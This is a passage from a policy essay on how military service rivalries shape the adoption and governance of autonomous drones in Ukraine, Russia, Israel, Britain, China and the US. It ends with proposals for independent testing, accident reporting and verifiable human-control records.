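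Syrskyi also had reasonable complaints. He thought a ministry that should concentrate on procurement was trying to command units in the field. Fedorov had moved part of the military payroll budget into buying drones, and Syrskyi answered that soldiers' salaries "are not a reserve for redistribution". According to OSW, other critics accused Fedorov of using algorithms to judge units without accounting for the conditions they faced. A brigade under constant bombardment may destroy fewer targets than one in a quiet sector, even if it is better led.

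Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July. Thousands protested, and on 21 July Zelensky also replaced Syrskyi as commander-in-chief with General Mykhailo Drapatyi, who had sided with Fedorov.

Officers in Ukraine's political crisis did not divide neatly by branch. Chatham House's *How the dismissal of Ukraine’s popular defence minister backfired for Zelenskyy* (2026) reports that critics associate Syrskyi with artillery and assault infantry, which makes the dispute look like old branches resisting drones. But Drapatyi graduated from a tank institute, and the Air Force's leaders were split. OSW's *Change of commander-in-chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (2026) lists the head of the Air Force among Syrskyi's public supporters, while Arhirova and Hatton's *Tech innovator and old guard general are focus of Ukraine's political crisis* (2026) reports that the Air Force's deputy commander resigned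 in protest at Fedorov's removal.

Posen's theory fits the episode better than branch rivalry does, because a civilian minister was backing unconventional commanders against the military leadership. Under Syrskyi, every line battalion had a drone company and every brigade had a drone battalion, so he was not trying to keep drones out of the army. He and Fedorov disagreed over who should allocate people and money.

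Under Drapatyi, the Ground Forces kept building their own drone organisation. By October 2026 they had created a directorate for uncrewed systems, called the "Drone Forces", to recruit and train drone units for ordinary brigades. Its head, Colonel Andrii Ostapenko, said in *У Сухопутних військах створили Дронові сили* that it does not compete with the Unmanned Systems Forces. The US Army had ordered a similar headquarters the day after Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command. In both countries the older service had a good practical reason to build its own drone organisation, because infantry need drones every day, but it also had a reason to keep a newer organisation from controlling all of them.

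Money limits the drone branch as much as other officers do. Brovdi said in PBS News' *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* that his forces had 14 per cent of the equipment they needed for their full campaign in Crimea. He blamed slow financing and said manufacturers could produce enough drones.

### How Ukraine chooses drones, and how autonomous they are

A Ukrainian unit can get a drone without persuading a rival branch to support a requirement. The Defence Ministry clears new models for military use, and units choose among them. Units earn points for confirmed enemy losses and spend them on the Brave1 Market, an online catalogue. The catalogue offers more than a thousand products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). If a drone keeps missing, a unit can spend its points on a different one.

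The points also affect safety, though nobody designed them for that. A unit needs at least two videos to confirm an enemy loss. A drone that searches for targets out of radio contact cannot send back its own video, so its unit would need other drones to film the strike. That gives units a small reason to keep a person watching. But a buyer cannot learn from the points how often a drone attacks the wrong target, unless the officials who check the videos also record that.

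Last-mile targeting is the most common form of AI on small attack drones. According to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot selects an object on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it if jamming cuts the video link. The Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous.

AI targeting on drones spread quickly. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. Trench Art, a military newsletter, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The technology has not greatly reduced the number of people needed for a strike. In 2026 CSIS still counted three to six people involved in a typical strike by one small drone, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether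 to attack.

Even so, the pilot's role may be shrinking. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (roughly, "Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), Kuzakov and Martyshchenko quote a description of AI that spots a target a kilometre away, before a person can see it. A pilot who approves such a target relies on the machine to identify it as well as to steer.

There is one public report of Ukrainian drones killing with no person involved in the final decision. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy describes a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed his account, and a developer may have a commercial motive for making such a claim. If it is true, the public learned of the test about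 two years after it happened.

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, but this is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of last-mile targeting. The rule may cover choosing a target but not steering towards one. If so, front-line units would have to make that distinction themselves, often while their drones are being jammed.

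### Russia's rival drone organisations

Russia's early drone units also grew up informally inside ordinary regiments, and some depended on volunteers for money. In August 2024 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, an economist with no military career, created the Rubicon centre to develop, buy and use uncrewed systems. FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes an organisation that gets its equipment straight from manufacturers and pays its members about what special operations troops earn. Its detachments try out new drones in combat, tell the makers what went wrong and teach other units what they have learned.

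Belousov also let Rubicon take drone crews from conventional regiments. Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to roughly 5,000 a year later. FPRI expects the regiments to lose some of their ability to find and hit targets, as Ukrainian brigades did when they gave up crews to the Drone Line. Neither army had enough good pilots to build elite drone units without weakening its other units.

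Russia then also created a separate drone branch. It announced the plan in December 2024, and by November 2025 the branch had its own regiments and battalions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025). Less than two years after Belousov set up Rubicon, it was competing for talent with the new branch's 50th Brigade. Rubicon's commander left to lead that brigade, and about 600 people moved too. There have also been several attempts to remove or shrink Rubicon's research centre.

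The branch had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025 and planned to have 165,000 a year later. It hoped to recruit 68,000 and to transfer 10,000 from the rest of the military. If it recruits only half as many as it hoped and keeps its goal, it will have to transfer 44,000.

Russian drone operators have a strong reason to want to join the new branch. The Insider's *Russian UAV operators less likely to be reassigned to assault units* reports that the branch makes commanders less likely to send drone operators on infantry assaults. In peacetime, officers look for a branch that will get them promoted, but a Russian drone operator may care more about one that keeps them alive. An infantry commander who is short of men has an equally strong reason to resist losing operators to the branch.

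Russia's older military organisations have kept their own drones. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* says Russia is forming drone units across all its services as well as in the separate branch. One field army, the 2nd Combined Arms Army, started its own version of the Drone Line in 2025, according to FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026).

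Little is publicly known about who in Russia decides how much a drone may do by itself. CSIS attributes Russia's progress with the V2U, a drone that can pick its own targets, partly to Russia not having the ethical and regulatory limits that Western militaries face. Jamming gives Russian units a clear military reason to want the drone, and there is no good evidence that one branch pushed for it to gain an advantage over another.

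### Israel and Britain: related aircraft, different uses

In Israel both the Air Force and the Artillery Corps fly armed drones, a fact that the military censor did not allow journalists to report until 2022. Israel became an early user of drones after Egyptian and Syrian missiles shot down many of its aircraft in 1973. In Lebanon in 1982 it used them to scout and deceive Syrian air defences before its pilots attacked. These early drones protected pilots, as does the Harpy, which hunts radars by itself, so an air force run by pilots had little reason to fear it.

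Israel's artillery has drones that can attack targets as well as find them for its guns. This gives gunners a mission that pilots might have claimed, but the Air Force has larger drones and many other missions. Battlefield need probably explains most of the arrangement, since an army that often fights close to home wants drones overhead constantly. Secrecy makes it hard to tell how much the two branches argued over it. Military leaders and lawyers set the rules for strikes, and little is public about whether gunners and pilots apply them differently.

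Britain developed its Watchkeeper from the Hermes 450, the drone that Israeli artillery units fly. The Royal Artillery used it unarmed, to watch the ground and find targets. Britain ordered the Watchkeeper in 2005 and hoped to field it by 2010, but it reached Afghanistan only in 2014, as British combat operations were ending. Several crashed, and in November 2024 the government announced that it would retire the fleet.

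The Royal Air Force bought the Reaper drone from the United States as an urgent purchase for Afghanistan. The Reaper was flying there by late 2007 and carrying weapons the next year. It served for well over a decade before a newer version, the Protector, replaced it. The RAF opened a separate career path for drone pilots, and the first graduates received their wings in 2013.

The RAF had an easier task with the Reaper than the Army had with the Watchkeeper, so comparing the two doesn't show that the air force managed its drone better. The RAF bought an aircraft that already worked, while the Army paid for extensive changes to one. The Reaper also flew only overseas, while the Watchkeeper trained in Britain, where it had to satisfy much stricter rules about sharing the sky with other aircraft. The public record doesn't show whether rivalry helped keep the Watchkeeper unarmed or the Army's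 gunners simply asked for an aircraft to spot targets.

In Britain, no single service has final authority over airworthiness. The Military Aviation Authority regulates aircraft from every service. Britain created it in 2010, after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft and its 14 crew over Afghanistan criticised how the RAF and its contractors had handled safety. Britain also publishes many of its accident inquiries, which allows rival services, manufacturers and members of parliament to question safety decisions. Investigators of a 2014 Watchkeeper crash, for example, found that the crew had switched on an override that disabled some of the drone's automatic protections. Readers of that finding could ask why the drone had such an override.

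### China

China's services presumably compete for money and missions, as other countries' services do, but outsiders rarely see it. China holds no open budget hearings where an admiral could criticize an air force program, and the Communist Party punishes officers who disagree in public.

Shifts in the balance among China's armed services are sometimes visible to outsiders. Before Xi Jinping's reforms of 2015 and 2016, army officers dominated the high command. The reforms gave the army a headquarters like those of the other services and made the missile force a full service. In 2023 the navy handed most of its land-based fighters and bombers to the air force. In the United States, a transfer that large would probably have led to years of hearings and leaks. In China, analysts can see that naval aviators lost aircraft, but not whether they resisted or what they received in return.

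There is even less evidence on autonomous weapons. China has displayed uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines, which suggests that several services want them. The displays do not show which service sponsored each machine or whether another tried to stop it. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, can impose a decision on all the services. Purges have removed many of its senior members, and outsiders can't tell whether a general was removed because of corruption, politics or a dispute over weapons.

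China has told the United Nations that it supports banning some autonomous weapons. But its proposed definition covers only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they start, so the ban would exclude most real designs. It is unknown which officials apply any such limit inside the Chinese military. Promotion records would be the best place to look for rivalry, because they would show whether officers who specialise in drones reach senior rank.

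### Which effects survive a war

Opponents within a service seem least able to block a useful weapon in wartime. Senior Ukrainian officers could humiliate the first head of the drone branch, but they couldn't stop brigades from flying drones that were visibly killing the enemy. Battlefield need explains the spread of drones in Ukraine and Russia better than rivalry does. The speed of that spread is also hard to reconcile with adoption-capacity theory, which would not predict that two large armies with Soviet habits would adopt such a disruptive weapon so fast.

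Rivalry better explains who owns the drones. Both countries saw fights over pilots, budgets and command that continued even when the front was in danger. Heavy demand for every kind of weapon probably made these fights milder. Ukraine's gunners still had plenty of targets, and few were likely to lose their jobs to drones. That could change after the war, when a smaller army has to choose between artillery brigades and drone brigades.

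No published figures show whether a separate drone branch is safer. Specialists should learn faster from mistakes, and Rubicon teaches ordinary units what it has learned. But Rubicon also develops the drones, tests them and uses them in combat, so it has few outsiders to tell it that a drone is unsafe.

Fast growth is a more immediate danger. FPRI reports that Rubicon lowered its standards to expand, and Ukraine shortened basic training for the Drone Line's recruits. The US Army made a similar mistake with its Patriot crews. Most Ukrainian drones still have a pilot who can notice errors, but a poorly trained crew with a more autonomous drone would have fewer chances to catch them.

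Ukraine could learn more than any other country about how often competing units hit the wrong targets, because it already collects videos of confirmed strikes from both its drone branch and its ordinary brigades. Reviewers could count the wrong targets in a random sample of all flights, including the failures that earn no points. They would have to compare crews flying the same type of drone at similar distances from the front, because a branch that prefers to strike far behind the front will encounter more civilian trucks than a brigade defending its own trench.

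## What this predicts for the governance of military AI

The record of branch rivalry suggests five predictions about autonomous weapons, all inferred from a small number of mostly American cases. For each prediction, the table gives a sign to look for by the end of 2028.

| Inference | What to look for by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Services field machines that assist an established branch before machines that replace it | Fighter pilots direct the Air Force's first combat-ready uncrewed jets, and no squadron flies them without crewed fighters |
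| Officials design or label programs to fall under lighter rules | New drones cluster just below the weight limits in Pentagon rules |
| A command that both promotes and buys autonomous weapons fields them faster and tests them less, unless an outside body can block it | Autonomous Warfare Command sends weapons to units before anyone outside it has reported on a realistic test |
| Safeguards last when a branch with money and careers owns them | Human-control training survives budget cuts only in services that count safety posts towards promotion |
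| Governments resist international rules that cover weapons a strong branch already operates | States at the Geneva talks insist on exempting ship and base defences that already fire automatically |

### Helpers before replacements

Officers in established branches write the requirements and rank programs for funding, so a machine that helps those branches faces little opposition. The Navy, for example, turned its carrier drone into a tanker, and the Air Force made its uncrewed jets wingmen.

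Services might field machines that help crews before machines that replace them even if no branch had anything to protect, because helping is often easier. Refuelling a fighter, for example, is simpler than finding a missile launcher on a defended coast. The Air Force's uncrewed jets should provide a fairer test of whether branches are protecting themselves, because either a pilot flying nearby or a controller on the ground could direct the same aircraft. If the Air Force never seriously tries ground control, technical difficulty will explain less of its choice, although the nearby pilot's radio link is harder to jam.

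The intercontinental missile is the best case against this prediction. Bomber generals dominated the US Air Force in the 1950s, and the missile could do a bomber's main job with no crew. Yet the Air Force had its first one, Atlas, ready for use in 1959 and hundreds of missiles by the mid-1960s. Fear of Soviet missiles and competition from the Army helped, and so did civilian officials, who gave the program its own organisation. The new robotics command and fear of China could have a similar effect today.

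### How a program finds the lighter rule

Program managers have an obvious incentive to change a design or a word when doing so avoids months of review. Since July 2025, units have been able to buy and test drones of up to 55 pounds with few outside approvals. Suppose companies bring out 200 new drones weighing between 45 and 65 pounds. If designers ignored the limit and the weights were evenly spread, about 50 drones would weigh between 50 and 55 pounds, and chance alone would rarely raise that number above 62. A count of 90 would suggest that designers were aiming for the limit. But the Pentagon already used 55 pounds to separate two classes of drone, so a researcher would have to compare designs from before and after July 2025.

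Services can also avoid the stricter rules when they adopt counter-drone weapons, because supervised weapons that protect bases can often skip senior review. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also trying to shorten the approval process for these weapons. Faster approval is reasonable when cheap drones threaten every base. But an interceptor used against drones above a base could also be used against them above enemy trenches, where the exemption for defending bases would not apply. The service that owns the interceptor would have to decide for itself that the new mission needed a review.

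The large sums on offer for autonomous warfare can encourage the opposite label, giving an office with a remotely piloted drone good reason to call it autonomous. The same drone could be "autonomous" in a budget request and "semi-autonomous" in the record that exempts it from review. Congressional staff with access to both documents could compare them. Some officers may prefer strict rules, since a hard test can win over sceptics, as it did for the Longbow Apache helicopter.

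### A buyer in a hurry

Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology. Its commander will look successful when drones reach the troops, and each month of testing delays their delivery. The harm from a rushed test may appear only after the commander has left.

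Suppose a commander serves for three years and fields a drone at the end of the first. The drone has a hidden fault that is equally likely to show itself at any time and takes five years to do so on average. The chance that it appears during the commander's remaining two years is

1 − e^(−2/5) ≈ 0.33.

A director with an eight-year term would have seven years left and about a 75 per cent chance of having to deal with the fault.

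Naval Reactors, whose director serves a term of that length, is the main counterexample to this prediction because it has stayed strict while judging its own designs. Autonomous Warfare Command could have a similar motive to be careful if its own troops fight with the drones it buys. Those troops will complain quickly if a drone won't fly, but they may not notice if it hits the wrong target.

The staff cuts at DOT&E have left fewer independent testers to challenge a weapon. In June 2026 President Trump also barred AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a system that troops depend on unless the government approves, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* (2026). A government can reasonably stop a company from switching off a weapon during a battle, but the same rule may make an engineer who discovers a dangerous fault wait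 for permission to correct it.

### Safeguards with an owner

A safeguard costs money every year, and nobody can point to the accidents it prevented, so it needs someone to defend it in budget meetings. Naval Reactors could defend the safeguards on submarine reactors, while John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, could only write warnings about the Patriot missile system. When Hegseth cut DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, no branch lost a mission or a command, so none had that reason to oppose the cut.

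The locks on nuclear weapons are evidence against this prediction, since civilians imposed them on reluctant services and the locks have lasted for decades. But once a lock is built into a weapon, nobody has to argue for it again every year, and presidents care much more about nuclear weapons than about small drones. Engineers could build some safeguards into autonomous weapons in the same way, such as a timer that disarms the warhead after an hour. If the service that owns the weapon is indifferent to safeguards, the timer should last longer than a training course would.

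A branch that owns a safeguard can also keep it in place for too long. If pilots have to approve every shot, their branch may defend that rule even after the machine has become better than they are at telling a tank from a tractor. That branch might also supply much of the evidence comparing pilots with the machine.

### Weapons already in service

Officers who operate a weapon can tell their government what it would lose under a ban. A weapon that exists only as a prototype has fewer defenders. Armies had not yet come to depend on lasers designed to blind people when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, banned them in 1995. By contrast, navies have relied on automatic defences such as the Phalanx gun for decades.

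The strongest evidence against this prediction comes from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, including the Pershing II, which the US Army's artillery branch had begun deploying in West Germany in 1983. The artillery branch could not save even a new and prestigious weapon once both countries' leaders wanted an agreement and each got something in return.

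Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping may have taken a small step of this kind in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A single drone strike would hardly count as a major operation, and neither country is known to have a machine that can start a major operation by itself. No branch therefore has to give up a weapon to keep the promise. Extending the promise to weapons the two countries' forces already use would be better evidence against the prediction.

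### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, the 128 members of the CCW agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only afterwards whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

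Many governments had wanted more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

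The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block one. Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and it objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States preferred voluntary rules and proposed five more years of talks about them. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. China has supported only a narrowly defined ban.

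Diplomats weakened the text through the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a proposal at about 2 a.m. to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any kind of negotiations. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording is consistent with this account.

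The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), which promotes the law of war, regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. Nakamitsu's view is defensible, since the experts now have a text to write and a deadline. But Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

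The conference provides only weak evidence that governments were protecting particular branches. The states that resisted binding rules operate automatic defences or armed drones, but New Zealand, whose frigates carry the Phalanx automatic gun, was among the seven that asked for a treaty. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" before anyone had listed the weapons that a treaty would cover, which seems more like an effort to protect the government's freedom of action than to protect a particular naval weapon. There is no public record of what officers told their delegations.

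Sherman (2022), in *Fighting in the Future Tense*, argues instead that the United States develops autonomous weapons despite growing objections abroad because the norms of international institutions collide with those of the world's security cultures. If so, we would expect governments to resist rules even for weapons that nobody operates yet. The drafting of such rules could help separate the two explanations. If reluctant governments accept a ban on machines that hunt people without supervision but insist on exempting existing ship defences, that would suggest that branches with weapons in service matter. If they resist the ban as strongly as limits on ship defences, Sherman's explanation would look better.

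### The Political Declaration

The United States already had a voluntary agreement of the kind it preferred in Geneva. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and that November it issued a revised version with other states. The declaration calls for legal reviews, training and testing throughout a system's life. It also says that senior officials should oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

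Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. Directive 3000.09 already required American forces to take most of the same measures, so no branch lost anything when the United States endorsed it. The declaration may have mattered more to some of the smaller states, which had no such policy and now had a list of measures to work from.

The Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn the American endorsement, but it has shown little interest in such promises. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign another non-binding statement, which about 35 of the 85 countries present supported.

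Nobody monitors whether states keep to the declaration, and its wording makes a breach hard to prove. For example, it calls for appropriate and rigorous testing but sets no minimum. Critics could say the United States broke this promise when it cut its independent testing office. The Pentagon could reply that the services still test their weapons and the remaining tests are appropriate.

### Who would have to keep the promise

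Suppose governments agree in 2028 that an operator must be able to stop any autonomous weapon before it strikes. A foreign minister signs the agreement, and the defence ministry's policy staff write it into a directive. The branch that wants the weapon then has to include a radio link and a stop control in its requirements for the weapon, and budget officials have to pay for them. Testers have to jam the link to see whether the control still works. Instructors have to teach operators when to use the control, and a commander under attack has to leave it switched on.

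Diplomats who negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons have no authority over most of the people who would carry it out. A branch that dislikes a rule requiring human control could comply by adding a button that operators rarely have time to press. It could also call the weapon semi-autonomous, if the treaty's definition allows.

Outsiders can check the early steps fairly well by reading the law and the directive and asking whether lawyers reviewed the weapon. The later steps are much harder. Inspectors could count the missiles that the 1987 treaty covered, but a software update can let a drone attack without human permission and leave its appearance unchanged. Wreckage may show which camera and computer the drone carried but not which mode it was in.

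Sealed records could help a little. For every strike, the state would store a log of who approved the target and immediately publish a short code calculated from the log. Changing the log later would produce a different code, so the state could keep the log secret until an investigation and still prove that nobody had altered it. If 5 per cent of the logs showed no human decision and inspectors opened 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

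1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

With 60 logs it would be about 95 per cent. But inspectors would miss any strike for which the state published no code, and they could not tell from a log whether the operator understood the picture on the screen. Units would also have to keep records that could incriminate them, and they are unlikely to do so reliably unless some office has the money and authority to make them.

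### A tester with the power to block

Governments can improve their own checks without waiting for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, currently cannot stop a brigade from using a small drone. If an independent tester could block fielding, companies and program offices would have a stronger reason to find faults early, because they would lose time and money if the tester found those faults late.

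One objection is that the tester could delay useful weapons. The public will blame the tester for approving a drone that kills friendly troops but probably not for soldiers who die waiting for a good one, so the tester has a reason to be too cautious. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the tester block a weapon only for inadequate testing and leaving civilian leaders to decide how much risk to accept. It could also set a deadline, after which the military would field the weapon unless the tester had objected in writing. The defense secretary could overrule the objection but would have to tell Congress why.

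The services could also capture the tester by supplying its staff, and a defense secretary could cut its budget. A fixed term for the director would help prevent capture. Protecting the budget is harder, since the Pentagon proposed deep cuts to DOT&E's budget despite a law meant to protect it. Congress can also pressure individual officials. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes provisions in the Senate's draft defense bill that restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. These restrictions affect the people responsible for the delay without cutting the troops' budget.

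### A shared record of accidents

Liang describes the Senate draft's repository of failures and near misses, through which the Navy could learn of a fault in software that the Army also uses. But a branch that reports honestly may look worse than one that doesn't.

Suppose infantry drones have 20 incidents in a year and officers report 90 per cent of them, while Army aviation has 40 and reports 30 per cent. The repository would show 18 incidents for the infantry and 12 for aviation. Aviation would look safer despite having twice as many incidents, and its officers could use the figures against the infantry in a budget dispute.

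Civil aviation offers a partial model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The military could offer officers similar protection, except for crimes and deliberate violations. Auditors could also review a random sample of flights to estimate how many incidents each branch failed to report.

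A repository of reports would barely delay fielding, since officers would add to it mostly after a weapon was in use. Secrecy is a more serious problem. An enemy could learn from the reports how to fool a drone, so the services have a good reason to classify them, but they could also use classification to hide the reports from one another. Safety officers in every service should therefore have access to the full reports, and the public could at least see the totals. Rivalry would then be useful, because a Navy officer competing with an Air Force drone program would have a reason to look for the drone's faults.

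### One safety authority across the services

An authority for autonomous weapons modelled on Britain's Military Aviation Authority would not be responsible for winning missions, and a company could not take a rejected drone to a more lenient service. Engineers who had studied a fault in one service's drone could look for it in the other services' drones.

A single authority could also put every weapon in one queue for approval, and its rules might suit quadcopters but not submarines. Its capture would do more damage than the capture of one service's safety board, because lenient standards would then apply to every service. Separate teams for air, land and sea could keep the queues shorter. A tester independent of the authority would make capture less dangerous, since an unsafe weapon would then have to get past both.

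The authority's greatest weakness might be that it would belong to no branch. An office that nobody's career depends on is easy to cut, as the cuts to DOT&E showed. The services could require officers to complete a tour there before commanding a large autonomous unit, much as submarine officers must pass the Naval Reactors examination. Those officers would know the rules, and some would have a reason to defend the authority later. But they might go easy on the service that decides their next promotion, so the authority would also need permanent civilian engineers.

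The United States already has part of such an authority in the Pentagon's drone manager, who controls safety certification for most drones but also has to buy them quickly. Moving certification to a separate official would not add another approval, so it need not slow anything down. Hegseth could make this change with a memo, although only a law would stop a later secretary from giving certification back to the drone manager.
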